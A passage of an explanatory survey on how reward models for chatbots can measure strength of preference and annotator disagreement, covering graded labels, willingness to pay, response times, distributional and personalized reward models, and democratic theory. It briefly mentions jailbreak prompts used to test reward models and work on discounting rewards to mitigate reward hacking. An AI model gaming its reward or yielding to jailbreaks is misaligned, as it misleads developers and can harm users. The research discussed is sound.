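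Agreement is a poor proxy for strength of preference when people disagree about what makes a response good, as they often do about taste, refusals and values. Suppose all four annotators slightly prefer a response without a polite closing sentence. On another pair, two clearly want the chatbot to refuse a request and two clearly want it to answer. The agreement score in *ResponseRank* is 0.5 for the closing sentence and 0 for the refusal, so training would favour a larger reward gap for the closing sentence. A gap near zero may be right for the refusal if both sides care equally and the developer wants to maximise average utility, but it does not mean that the annotators care little about the choice.

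On questions of value, agreement also depends on who is on the panel. Ten members of one religious community might all prefer the same answer about assisted dying, giving a margin of 1. If the developer replaced five of them with people who preferred the other answer, the margin would fall to 0, even though the five who stayed would feel as strongly as before.

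## How can strength of preference be measured directly?

A developer can measure how much people care about a choice by asking annotators to grade their preference, asking what they would pay for the response they prefer, or timing how long they take to decide. Payments come closest to a common scale for comparing one person's preferences across prompts. All three methods require further assumptions to compare strength of preference between people.

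### Graded answers

The cheapest option is to let annotators grade their preferences. For Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta asked annotators whether the response they chose was significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Meta then used the grade to set the margin in the loss. Padmakumar and colleagues later used the same kind of loss, but based the margin on agreement between annotators.

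One version of the loss used margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0. At a reward gap of zero, the gradient pushing the gap up is 0.95 for a significant preference, 0.73 for a slight one and 0.50 for a negligible one. Meta picked the margins by hand, and nothing in the annotators' answers shows that "significantly better" means three times as much as "slightly better". Like the hard-label loss, this loss has no finite optimum, even for a negligible preference.

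For Llama 3, Meta collected similar grades but used them to filter pairs. It treated the top two grades as equal and discarded all pairs with lower ones, as Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*.

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, three to five annotators graded each pair from "slightly better" to "much better" in either direction. They could reject both responses as invalid but couldn't declare a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely for small differences. The paper compared the margin with a second way of using these grades, which multiplies the ordinary loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the grade, as if a "much better" pair appeared in the data three times.

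On RewardBench, the ordinary loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5%, and the scaled loss scored 92.7%. The researchers also trained chatbots with DPO using each of the three losses and tested them on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares a chatbot's answers with those of a GPT-4 model. They scored 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9%, with a margin of error of almost three points. The grades therefore helped the reward model a little but made no measurable difference to the chatbots on this test.

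These data also record strength only where people agree. The researchers kept the three most similar grades for each pair and averaged them. They dropped the pair if the three grades were more than two points apart or if the average rounded to zero. Because the scale had no tie option, three grades can pass both rules only if they all favour the same response. These rules would exclude a pair with grades of −3, −1, 2 and 3, even though it has strong preferences on both sides.

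### Learning what the grades mean

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, replace the hand-picked margins with cut-offs that the model learns from the data. They assume that an annotator perceives the reward gap *d* plus some logistic noise, and reports the grade whose interval contains the result. If *c*_k is the upper cut-off for grade *k*, then

P(grade *k* or lower) = σ(*c*_k − *d*)

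Suppose the cut-offs are at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching ones below zero, and the reward gap in favour of A is 2. An annotator will call A much better about 27% of the time, better about 35% and slightly better about 20%. They will call A and B equal about 11% of the time and prefer B the rest of the time.

Most grades now give the gap a finite target. With these cut-offs, the loss for "slightly better" is lowest at a gap of 1, so training on that grade lowers any gap above 1. Only the top grade still pushes the gap up without limit. But the model measures gaps relative to the noise and uses the same cut-offs for all annotators, so it can't distinguish someone who says "much better" freely from someone with strong preferences.

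The researchers trained reward models from three language models on two datasets and tested each on two benchmarks. They compared their method with the margin loss, the scaled loss and a loss that turns grades into soft labels, such as 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.65 for the weakest. The main version of their method beat all three in seven of the twelve comparisons. Its results ranged from 4.1 percentage points above the best of the three to 3.9 points below.

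It was clearly better at predicting the grades themselves. On 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, it predicted the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one grade 73% of the time. Models trained with the older losses, with cut-offs fitted afterwards, reached at most 16% and 49%.

Higher benchmark accuracy is weaker evidence that a model has learned strength of preference. Afsharrad and colleagues shifted 25% to 100% of the training labels by one grade, and the average RewardBench score stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. The learned cut-offs can adjust to such a shift, which is useful if annotators are generally too generous. But the result also suggests benchmark scores depend little on the exact grades.

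It is also unclear how stable grades are, because the retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* checked only whether participants preferred the same response again.

### Grades as population shares

Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response, then using 0.75 as a soft label in training. This method treats strength of preference as a vote share, which reverses the mistake other researchers make when they read vote shares as strength of preference.

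It assumes that annotators' average grade equals the population's vote share, whatever scale they use. For example, if 80% of people prefer A, and annotators can grade A as "worse" (0), "same" (0.5) or "better" (1), then 40% might answer "same" and 60% "better", for an average of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. Liu and colleagues compare this to a competition, described in 1907, in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their average guess was 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight.

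But those people were all estimating the same fact, while annotators normally report their own preferences. If everyone slightly prefers A, the average grade is 0.75 and the vote share is 1, so the assumption fails. It can hold if annotators use the grades to predict how other people would vote. Someone who finds a joke insulting but expects most people to enjoy it should then grade the joke as better.

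The researchers prove that finer grades reduce sampling noise if the assumption holds. In their experiment, a small Llama model's RewardBench accuracy rose from 76.7% with two possible labels to 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five. However, they generated the labels from another reward model's probabilities in a way that made the assumption true, so the experiment doesn't show how people would use the 75% guideline.

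### Willingness to pay

Grades rank preferences by strength, but they don't show whether one strong preference outweighs two weak ones. Whitfill and Slocum argue that developers need this information because training improves some answers at the expense of others.

The proof uses two models and two prompts. Model 1 answers the first prompt better, and model 2 answers the second better. One developer cares more about the first prompt and so prefers model 1, while another cares more about the second and prefers model 2. Both agree on which answer is better for each prompt, so they would supply identical comparisons. A training method that uses only those comparisons must choose the same model for both developers, so one of them gets the model they like less.

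The problem therefore arises even if everyone agrees about every pair of responses. But the proof assumes that people choose without noise, since noise could carry some information about strength of preference.

Whitfill and Slocum's solution is to ask annotators for the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. If *w* is the amount for A over B, the loss is

loss = (*d* − *w*)²

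Training widens the reward gap if it is smaller than *w* and narrows it if it is larger. When several people name amounts for the same pair, the best-fitting gap is the average of those amounts. If the ten people who judged the joke earlier could report their utilities this way, the fitted gap would be their average utility, −1.7, and the model would learn to leave the joke out.

The DPO version of this loss resembles identity preference optimization, except that the payment replaces the fixed target. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough data, training a reward model on payments and maximising its average score selects the best available model. The proof assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to the person paying.

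To test the idea, they had five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, give more than 25,000 judgments on pairs from two public datasets. The annotators reported that naming an amount took 6 to 10% longer than choosing between the two. In one example, an annotator valued a list of common data structures 6.34 more than a response that consisted only of "#NAME?". In another, a slightly more formal and informative explanation of the term "nuclear family" was worth only 0.13 more than the alternative. For some judgments, the unit was a reference improvement worth 1 instead of money.

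The Bradley–Terry model describes the noise in choices on a given pair. It doesn't predict how much utility differences vary from pair to pair, which depends on the responses in the dataset. Whitfill and Slocum found that the amounts were more concentrated around the middle than a logistic distribution, and they treat this as evidence against the model, but their finding is about variation across pairs.

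### Three tests of payments

In the first experiment, annotators compared two models that differed on only three prompts. They chose the better response to each prompt, named a payment for it, and then said which model they preferred overall. Training on these payments favoured the model they preferred, or one they liked equally, in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on payments was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%.

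This is the best evidence that payments measure strength of preference, because the payments could be checked against a separate judgment, the person's overall verdict. However, the same person gave both, and may have added up the payments to reach the verdict. The result shows that people's payments fit their own priorities, but not that one person's payments can be compared with another's.

The second experiment treated a reward model's scores as the true utilities. A language model trained on the exact reward gaps achieved a 50% higher average reward than one trained only on which response won. It also had a higher average reward after 2,000 training steps than the other model had after 14,000. Real people can't report their utilities without error, so the result shows how much payments could help in the ideal case.

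In the third experiment, Whitfill and Slocum trained language models on the human data. The table shows how often each model favoured the response the annotator preferred, and how often it won on Arena-Hard.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | DPO with payments |
|---|---|---|
| All held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
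| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard wins | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on payments made the model worse on style and somewhat better on substance. Whitfill and Slocum see this as the intended effect, since annotators would usually pay less for better style than for better substance. The tradeoff is reasonable if the payments accurately reflect what matters.

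The evidence is weaker than the first experiment's, though. Most of the accuracies are close to chance (50%), and they depend heavily on the penalty coefficient β. With β at 0.01 instead of 0.1, the model trained on payments favoured the preferred response on 65% of held-out pairs, compared with 50% for ordinary DPO. With β at 0.25, the figure was 34% for both. On Arena-Hard, which has 500 prompts, the improvement is about ten extra wins.

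### What a payment measures

The annotators didn't spend any money. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research that found no large difference between hypothetical and real payments, but that research didn't involve chatbots. An annotator paid 15 dollars an hour also has little use for most of the answers. Someone with an exam tomorrow might pay far more for a correct list of data structures than someone who is only labelling it. The amount people offer also depends on what they know. An annotator who doesn't realise that one of two drug doses is dangerous will offer little for the safe one.

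Wealth also distorts comparisons between people. If two students care equally about an answer, but one can spare 20 dollars and the other only 2, the first will seem to care ten times as much. In the earlier example of the college admissions chatbot, the students who most need information about grants might offer less for it than others would, because they have low incomes.

Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by their standard deviation to put annotators on a similar scale. This limits the influence of wealth and of a habit of naming large numbers, but it also removes differences in how much people care. Suppose one annotator offers $10 for major improvements and $1 for minor ones, and another offers $1 and 10 cents. Dividing makes their answers identical. The second annotator may be poorer, or may care less about what chatbots write, and a researcher can't tell which from the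 amounts.

Whitfill and Slocum justify this step with a theorem that multiplying utilities by a constant doesn't change the preferences they represent. That is true for one person, but dividing different people's utilities by different constants can change which response has the higher average. Suppose the four people insulted by the joke feel ten times as strongly as the other six about every pair they judge. After the division, everyone counts equally, and the joke wins six to four.

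This matters less for Whitfill and Slocum's own goal, which is to follow only the developer's preference. Dividing by the spread still shows which prompts matter most to each annotator. But a developer who wants to maximise average utility would also need to know how much one person cares compared with another.

### How fast people choose

Response times can reveal something about strength without asking people to report it. The usual theory is the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists developed to explain both what people choose and how long they take. It assumes that a person comparing A and B gathers noisy evidence over time. The running total starts at zero, drifts towards the preferred response at a speed *v*, which is the difference in utility, and fluctuates randomly along the way. The person chooses A if the total reaches a threshold *b*, and B if it reaches −*b*. This gives

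P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*bv*))

average decision time = (*b*/*v*) · tanh(*bv*)

where tanh is a curve that rises from −1 to 1. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model, with a reward gap of 2*bv*. The second adds information that votes lack. The table shows both for a threshold of 1.

| Difference in utility, *v* | Share choosing A | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
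| 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.20 |
| 10 | almost 1 | 0.10 |

Votes would be nearly the same for a preference of strength 5 as for one of strength 10, but people would decide twice as fast at 10. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) finds that response times help most when preferences are strong and add little when they are weak. In its example, an online shop's customers skip nearly every recommended product. Their choices reveal little about which products they dislike most, but they may skip those faster.

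If choosing A counts as +1 and choosing B as −1, the average choice divided by the average time equals *v*/*b*. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) use this relationship to build a loss for reward models, designed so that small errors in the predicted times have little effect on the scores. They tested it on pairs of AI-generated images, and training with this loss recovered the true scores more accurately than training on choices alone. But they simulated the choices and times with the drift-diffusion model, and they assume that everyone shares one reward function.

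### One choice from each person

When people differ, dividing the average choice by the average time no longer gives the average difference in utility. If everyone who judged the joke had a threshold of 1, the ratio would be −0.19, while the average difference in utility is −1.7.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by converting each decision into an estimate of utility before averaging. The estimate is positive for a choice of A and negative for a choice of B, and faster choices get more weight. With a threshold of 1, choosing A after 0.1 units of time counts as 9, after 0.5 units as about 1, and after a full unit as 0.16.

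The researchers derive the weights so that the expected value of a person's weighted choice equals their difference in utility, however large it is. A single choice is a very noisy estimate, but the average over many people approaches the average difference in utility, which is −1.7 for the joke. Nobody has to answer twice, and the developer doesn't need to know who made which choice.

The weights depend on the threshold, which the researchers estimate from how often very fast decisions occur. These decisions happen mostly by luck, when random fluctuations carry the total straight to the threshold, and they are rarer when the threshold is further away.

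With unlimited data, the method finds the response with the highest average utility, so its distortion is 1. It can do this because it uses times as well as votes, whereas the earlier proof that anonymous votes can't reveal average utility applies to votes alone. To compare many different responses, the method requires each person's utility to be a weighted sum of known features.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses response times to help a reward model adapt to people whose preferences it hasn't seen before. The paper assumes that the threshold is known and the same for everyone.

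### Caution, reading and boredom

The most fragile part of the method is its assumption that everyone has the same threshold. Cautious people have high thresholds because they gather more evidence before choosing. Echenique and colleagues prove that, if thresholds vary, the estimated threshold approaches the lowest one in the population. Cautious people then count for too little. For someone with a threshold of 2, a choice after 2 units of time should count as about 0.5, but it counts as only 0.004 if the estimated threshold is 1.

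Small differences between thresholds are less of a problem. If caution depends on something the developer can observe, such as the type of task, the developer can also estimate a separate threshold for each group.

Reading time is a bigger obstacle for chatbot responses. Echenique and colleagues can correct for a delay that is the same for every decision, but they leave random or varying delays to future work. The two answers about a gold or silver necklace in an earlier section total 409 words, which take about 100 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. If the decision itself takes a few seconds, ordinary differences in reading speed could easily hide the decision time. People may also decide before they finish reading. Echenique and colleagues suggest treating the effect of length as part of a person's utility, which would let the model account for some of this.

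Bored annotators cause a different error, because clicking at once without reading looks like a very strong preference. If such clicks are random, they roughly cancel out and only add noise. But if these annotators tend to pick the longer response, the method will greatly overstate how much people like length.

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on simulated decisions and on real choices about money. In the simulations, the method's error kept shrinking as the data grew, while the error from choices alone levelled off. The real choices came from 98 people, who made 13,793 choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. The researchers estimated each person's preferences from that person's own choices and used the average as the target. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the method's estimate was within about 4 degrees of the target's direction, compared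 with 6 to 7 degrees for choices alone.

That is a real improvement, but the task had only two features, the extra money and the delay, and people could read each question almost instantly. Such decisions are much easier to time than comparisons of two long answers. The target also relied on a Bradley–Terry model for each person, so it was not an independent measure of how much they cared.

The researchers urge developers to record response times because it costs almost nothing. MultiPref already includes them, but in *ResponseRank* these times worked no better than a random order.

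Even perfectly measured response times would not separate how much an annotator cares about a difference from how easily they notice it. The drift-diffusion model treats the rate at which evidence accumulates as the difference in utility, but people may also decide quickly because a difference is obvious. For example, an annotator could reject a response with a glaring spelling mistake faster than one with a subtle but dangerous medical error.

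### Cost, comparability and exaggeration

The three methods have different costs and rely on different assumptions about people.

| Method | Extra cost | Assumption needed to compare people | Easiest way to exaggerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades | Very low | Everyone means the same by "much better" | Always choose the top grade |
| Payments | 6 to 10% more time | A dollar is worth the same to everyone | Name a very large amount |
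| Response times | Almost none to record, but reading time is hard to remove | Everyone is equally cautious and has equally noisy evidence | Click quickly |

The assumption about grades looks doubtful, since annotators from the two companies that worked on HelpSteer3 used the scale differently. A developer could estimate separate cut-offs for each annotator, but this would have the same drawback as dividing payments by their spread, because it would treat a person who often feels strongly as someone who merely uses strong words.

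Grades limit exaggeration because the scale has a maximum. A single payment has no upper limit, and with a squared loss, one person who names a sum a thousand times larger than everyone else's can largely determine the average. Response times are harder to fake if people don't know that developers use them. Once people know, they can give their choices more weight by rushing. Under Echenique and colleagues' weights, a choice made after 0.1 units of time counts more than twice as much as one made after 0.2.

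Charging real money would discourage people from inflating their payments, but it would give wealthier people more influence. Whitfill and Slocum suggest a fixed budget as one alternative for future research. If each annotator had 100 points to divide among 50 pairs, exaggerating on one pair would leave less for the others. But because everyone would have the same total influence, the points would show which pairs matter most to a person, not whether that person cares more than others.

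"Vote Shares as Training Labels" also suggests inferring strength from choices between lotteries. For example, a developer could ask people for the highest chance of a dangerous medical answer they would accept in exchange for better style in every other conversation. Someone whose limit is one in a thousand values avoiding the medical error about a thousand times as much as the improvement in style. Such questions don't require money, but many people find small probabilities hard to judge.

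A developer could keep costs down by combining methods. Annotators could grade every pair but name payments for only a few hundred, which would show how much stronger a preference each person means by "much better" than by "slightly better". The developer could then compare the strength of one person's preferences across prompts. Comparing two people would still require an assumption about what a dollar is worth to each of them.

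## How can a reward model keep strength and disagreement apart?

A reward model can record disagreement separately from strength if it predicts a range of scores for each response, or a different score for each person, instead of a single number. To predict a range, the model also needs graded labels, because votes alone don't determine the range's size. Even with such labels, current models are only somewhat better than chance at identifying pairs that annotators disagree on.

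### What a single score hides

*Diverging Preferences* trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, some on the majority's choice and some on every annotator's judgment, and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores, had an average reward gap of 1.57 on pairs where annotators agreed. Where annotators had strong preferences on both sides, the gap was 1.34, which is closer to the gap for agreement than to the 0.86 on pairs where most annotators rated the responses equally.

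Training on every vote made the Bradley–Terry models less confident about all pairs. On MultiPref, the average probability they gave their favoured response fell from 0.79 to 0.67 when annotators agreed, and from 0.66 to 0.58 for ties. But the reward gaps still didn't distinguish divided pairs from agreed ones. The researchers measured this with AUROC, here the chance that a detector ranks a random divided pair as more divided than a random agreed one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The single-score models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 when a small reward gap was the sign of division.

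A small gap between a reward model's scores for two responses is a poor sign that annotators disagree, because the gap can also be small when everyone finds the responses equally good. The gap can also be large when annotators disagree. People often disagree over conspicuous differences, such as length, and those differences probably also have a large effect on the scores.

### A range of scores

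Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a remedy that they call distributional preference learning. Their reward model predicts a distribution of possible scores for each response. In one version, the distribution is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In another, the model gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. Training makes it likely that a random draw from the winner's distribution exceeds one from the loser's. For bell curves,

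P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. This is Thurstone's law with uncorrelated impressions, except that a language model predicts the typical values and the spreads from the text. The researchers want the spread to capture *hidden context*, which is anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't part of the model's input, such as who the annotator is.

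Votes on one pair can't reveal the spread, but votes on many pairs contain some information about it. In a simulation, each option was a number between 0 and 1. Its utility equaled the number below 0.8, but above 0.8 it was either twice the number or zero, with equal probability. So 0.9 wins half of its comparisons with 0.1 and half of those with 0.7, although 0.7 always beats 0.1. A single score for each option can't produce this pattern, but a wide spread can approximate it, and the model predicted wide spreads for options above 0.8.

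The researchers then used HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They didn't tell the model which instruction applied to which pair. To measure hidden context, they calculated *r*², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses' mean scores. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and only 0.53 for the two combined, so the model had detected the conflict between the two instructions.

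The version with evenly spaced scores showed the same drop, but with different values (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41). *r*² is therefore useful for comparing datasets under one model, but not as an absolute measure of disagreement. The conflict also came from two sets of instructions, and this kind of conflict may be easier to detect than differences in taste.

### Why the range needs graded labels

Fang and colleagues point out that multiplying every μ and σ by the same number leaves all predicted vote shares unchanged, which is the scale confound again. In their experiments, a model trained only on votes also predicted strongly correlated means and spreads, so the spread added little separate information.

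*Diverging Preferences* sets the scale of its scores using how strongly annotators said they preferred a response. In its mean-and-variance model, response A's score minus response B's follows a bell curve, and each answer an annotator can give corresponds to an interval of that difference. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and anything higher is a significant preference for A. The intervals for B mirror these. Training brings the predicted share of each answer close to the share of annotators who gave it.

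Suppose A's score minus B's has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1 on one pair, and a mean of 1.01 and a standard deviation of 4 on another. A wins 60% of forced votes on both pairs, but the mean and standard deviation separate strength of preference from disagreement.

| | Narrow spread | Wide spread |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, A minus B | 0.25 | 1.01 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 4 |
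| Forced votes for A | 60% | 60% |
| A significantly better | 11% | 45% |
| A slightly better | 30% | 10% |
| Tie | 37% | 10% |
| B slightly better | 19% | 9% |
| B significantly better | 4% | 26% |

The graded answers are enough to recover both the mean and the standard deviation. On the pair with the wide spread, 45% of answers lie above 1.5, so 1.5 is 0.122 standard deviations above the mean. Another 26% lie below −1.5, so −1.5 is 0.628 standard deviations below the mean. The two cut-offs are therefore 3 units, or 0.75 standard deviations, apart. This makes the standard deviation 3/0.75 = 4 and the mean 1.5 − 0.122 × 4 = 1.01.

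This works only if people mean the same thing by "significantly better". The pair with the narrow spread would produce exactly the answers in the right-hand column if its annotators called any difference above 0.375 significant and any difference below 0.125 a tie. The developer can still tell which pair has the wider spread if the same people judge both. Otherwise, annotators who use "significantly better" for smaller differences can appear to disagree more than they do.

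Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for single responses. How often a response's utility exceeds each of two fixed thresholds, such as "acceptable" and "good", determines both the mean and the spread of that utility. With such labels, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1% for models trained on MultiPref. However, the labels came from an existing reward model or from AI judges, not from several people. They therefore brought in outside knowledge about quality, which may explain much of the gain, and contained no direct information about how people differ.

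### Detecting divided pairs

*Diverging Preferences* compared its mean-and-variance model with single-score models and with its own version of Siththaranjan and colleagues' method. It also tested a classifier that predicts how many annotators will give a response each rating from 1 to 5. The classifier flags a response as divisive if both a 1 and a 5 are likely, while the mean-and-variance model flags pairs with wide spreads and similar means.

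| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, votes only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, graded labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier over ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

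Graded labels improved detection without reducing accuracy. The version trained only on votes did much worse at predicting preferences, but this may not be true of the method in general. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' own test on helpfulness, the method was as accurate as an ordinary reward model, at about 68%.

An AUROC of 0.615 is still low. Suppose one pair in ten is divided, and the detector's scores for divided and agreed pairs form two bell curves of equal width. If a developer flags the highest-scoring tenth of pairs, only about 18% of the flagged pairs will be divided.

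Some false alarms are unavoidable if the model predicts a separate spread for each response. If two responses contained the same divisive joke, people's opinions of each would vary widely, but hardly anyone would prefer one to the other. The mean-and-variance model allows for this during training by assuming that the two responses' scores are more closely correlated when more annotators declare a tie. A new pair has no annotator votes, so the model uses only the two means and spreads.

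A single bell curve also can't show whether people form two camps or are spread evenly between extremes. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, address this with a model that refines random noise into a score, so repeated runs give different scores. They drew 32 scores for each response and checked whether the scores formed separate clusters. They did for 38% of HelpSteer2 responses whose helpfulness ratings differed by at most one point, and for 63% of those that received both low and high ratings. Clusters are therefore more common when people disagree, but they also appear for many responses on which people agree.

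The items with the most disagreement seem to be the hardest to identify. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found that predicted variances cluster in the middle of the range and are too low for these items. Models that predicted the whole distribution of ratings often ranked items by disagreement better than models that predicted the variance directly, which fits the classifier's good result on HelpSteer2.

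### One score function per person

A spread shows that people differ, but not who prefers what. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give each person their own score function. Their model learns a set of features that everyone shares and a set of weights for each person:

score for person *h* = *w*_h1 × feature 1 + *w*_h2 × feature 2 + …

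Suppose one feature measures detail and another measures brevity. A long answer scores 3 for detail and 0 for brevity, and a short answer scores 0 and 2. Someone with weights of 0.9 on detail and 0.1 on brevity prefers the long answer by 2.5. Someone with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 prefers the short one by 1. The model can represent both preferences, while a pooled model can represent only a compromise between them.

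For a new user, the developer keeps the features fixed and learns only the weights. In simulations where people liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length, about 30 comparisons were enough to adapt well to a new person. Retraining only the last layer of an ordinary pooled model did no better than leaving the model unchanged. The training data must therefore record which judgments came from the same person, but it doesn't need people's names.

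It also needs many annotators. Barreto and colleagues prove an upper limit on the model's error that doesn't shrink to zero if the number of annotators is fixed, however many comparisons each one makes. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) adds that the annotators must be diverse enough to reveal the features that matter. If every annotator likes long answers, the model can't learn from their choices how to serve someone who doesn't.

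Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, tested a similar method on real users. They trained it on 643 people from PRISM and adapted it to 643 others, with about four comparisons from each person. It predicted 71.0% of the new people's choices correctly, compared with 61.0% for a pooled model. On summaries of Reddit posts, with 50 comparisons from each new person, accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 66.7%. Since no two people in PRISM rated the same item, the gain on PRISM doesn't directly show that the method can predict how people will divide over one pair.

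*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests that ability more directly, with pairs of responses that are equally good in general but differ in how well they suit a particular user. Leading reward models did poorly on it.

Developers can use the same approach for groups by training one score function per group, or by describing each person as a mixture of a few typical users. PAL, an earlier method that uses such mixtures, correctly predicted 70.8% of choices for people in its PRISM training data but only 59.0% for new people.

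Giving each person their own score function separates disagreement from choice noise, but it doesn't put different people's strength of preference on a common scale. In Barreto and colleagues' model, larger weights can mean that someone cares more or that they choose more consistently. Bose and colleagues require each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. This prevents anyone from dominating an average, but it also means the model can't represent a person who cares twice as much about everything as someone else.

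### Using an estimate of disagreement

If people differ over the length of an answer or the meaning of an unclear request, a chatbot can ask the user. Current tests may discourage this. *Diverging Preferences* used its classifier to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI judge scores chatbots' answers. At least one chatbot asked for clarification on six of these prompts, and the judge marked that response down in five of those six cases. On 21 of the 50, some chatbots refused and others complied, and the judge always preferred compliance. The researchers recommend removing such prompts from general benchmarks.

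Another option is to personalise the reward model. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) lists several ways to use a reward model for one user. A developer can train a separate chatbot or a small add-on for each person, steer a shared chatbot while it writes, or generate several answers and pick the one with the highest score for that user. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes using the individual models as a jury when everyone must receive the same answer.

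A cautious developer can penalise responses whose predicted scores are widely spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined HH-RLHF data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25% of the time. The version with evenly spaced scores did so 32% of the time when the researchers compared means, but only 13% when they compared the 1st percentile of each distribution. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly gives less weight during training to rewards on which annotators disagree.

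Caution can penalize a response that some people love, because strong liking raises the standard deviation just as strong dislike does. In the earlier examples of the explained technical term and the insulting joke, the utility differences have the same standard deviation, 2.7. Subtracting twice that amount would rightly count against the joke, but it would also turn the explanation's average advantage of 2.8 into a disadvantage of 2.6.

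Finally, a developer can drop divided pairs from the training data. This makes sense if the votes are mostly noise, but the chatbot's behaviour on those questions will then depend on what it learned from other pairs. With current detectors, it would also remove many pairs that people agree on.

### What the spread still mixes together

A wide predicted spread can mean that people are divided, that each person's choices are noisy, or that the model has seen too few similar examples. Siththaranjan and colleagues intend their spread to exclude the third, but their definition of hidden context includes both noisy decisions and differences between people. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) interprets the spread of a single output both as the model's confidence and as disagreement among annotators.

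How to interpret uncertainty about a reward depends partly on what the developer assumes. *RewardUQ* (2026) explains that if each response has one true reward and only people's choices are random, uncertainty about the reward can come only from what the model hasn't learned. If the reward itself varies, that uncertainty also includes randomness that more data won't remove.

Confusing these causes can lead to the wrong remedy. A reward model trained on few legal questions in Icelandic may predict a wide spread for an answer that every Icelandic lawyer would reject. Collecting more examples would help, but asking users about their taste wouldn't. A developer can estimate the uncertainty due to limited data by training several models on different samples of the data and measuring how much their predictions differ. Separating the remaining spread into division and noise would still require some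 annotators to judge the same pairs twice.

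## Should strength of preference count when people disagree?

Strength of preference should count if a developer wants to benefit people as much as possible, but not if the goal is to give everyone an equal say or to mirror how opinion is divided. Political theorists and economists have long argued over these goals, and much of their disagreement is about whether we can compare how much different people care.

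### An intense minority

Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, begin with two couples deciding what to do after dinner. They could play bridge, see a film, listen to chamber music or sit and talk. Three of them hardly mind which they do. The fourth, Mr Smith, is tired, has heard chamber music all afternoon and badly wants to sit and talk. Kendall and Carey write that some theorists would let Smith have his way even if the other three all preferred the same alternative, because this would be fairer and less likely to cause a quarrel.

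The political scientist Robert Dahl raised the same problem for whole countries in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). If a bare majority slightly prefers one policy and almost as many people strongly prefer another, Dahl thought that even supporters of majority rule might find the result intolerable. But he saw no procedural solution. According to Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of student notes on the book, he rejected both judicial review and the equal representation of American states in the Senate. Equal representation helps people in small states whether or not they feel strongly.

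Kendall and Carey complain that Dahl defends his exception by appealing to political stability, not ethics. They also reject the view that intense preferences should win just because they are intense. Smith's case is persuasive partly because his friends can see that he is tired and can expect the same consideration from him another evening, but annotators are usually strangers who never meet.

### Harsanyi's theorem

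In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave an ethical argument for counting strength of preference. It starts from choices between gambles, which *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) illustrates with fruit. Suppose Ann likes bananas most and coconuts least. If she likes a strawberry as much as a gamble with a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut, the strawberry's utility is 0.7 on a scale where a coconut is 0 and a banana is 1. This works if her preferences between gambles are consistent in certain ways.

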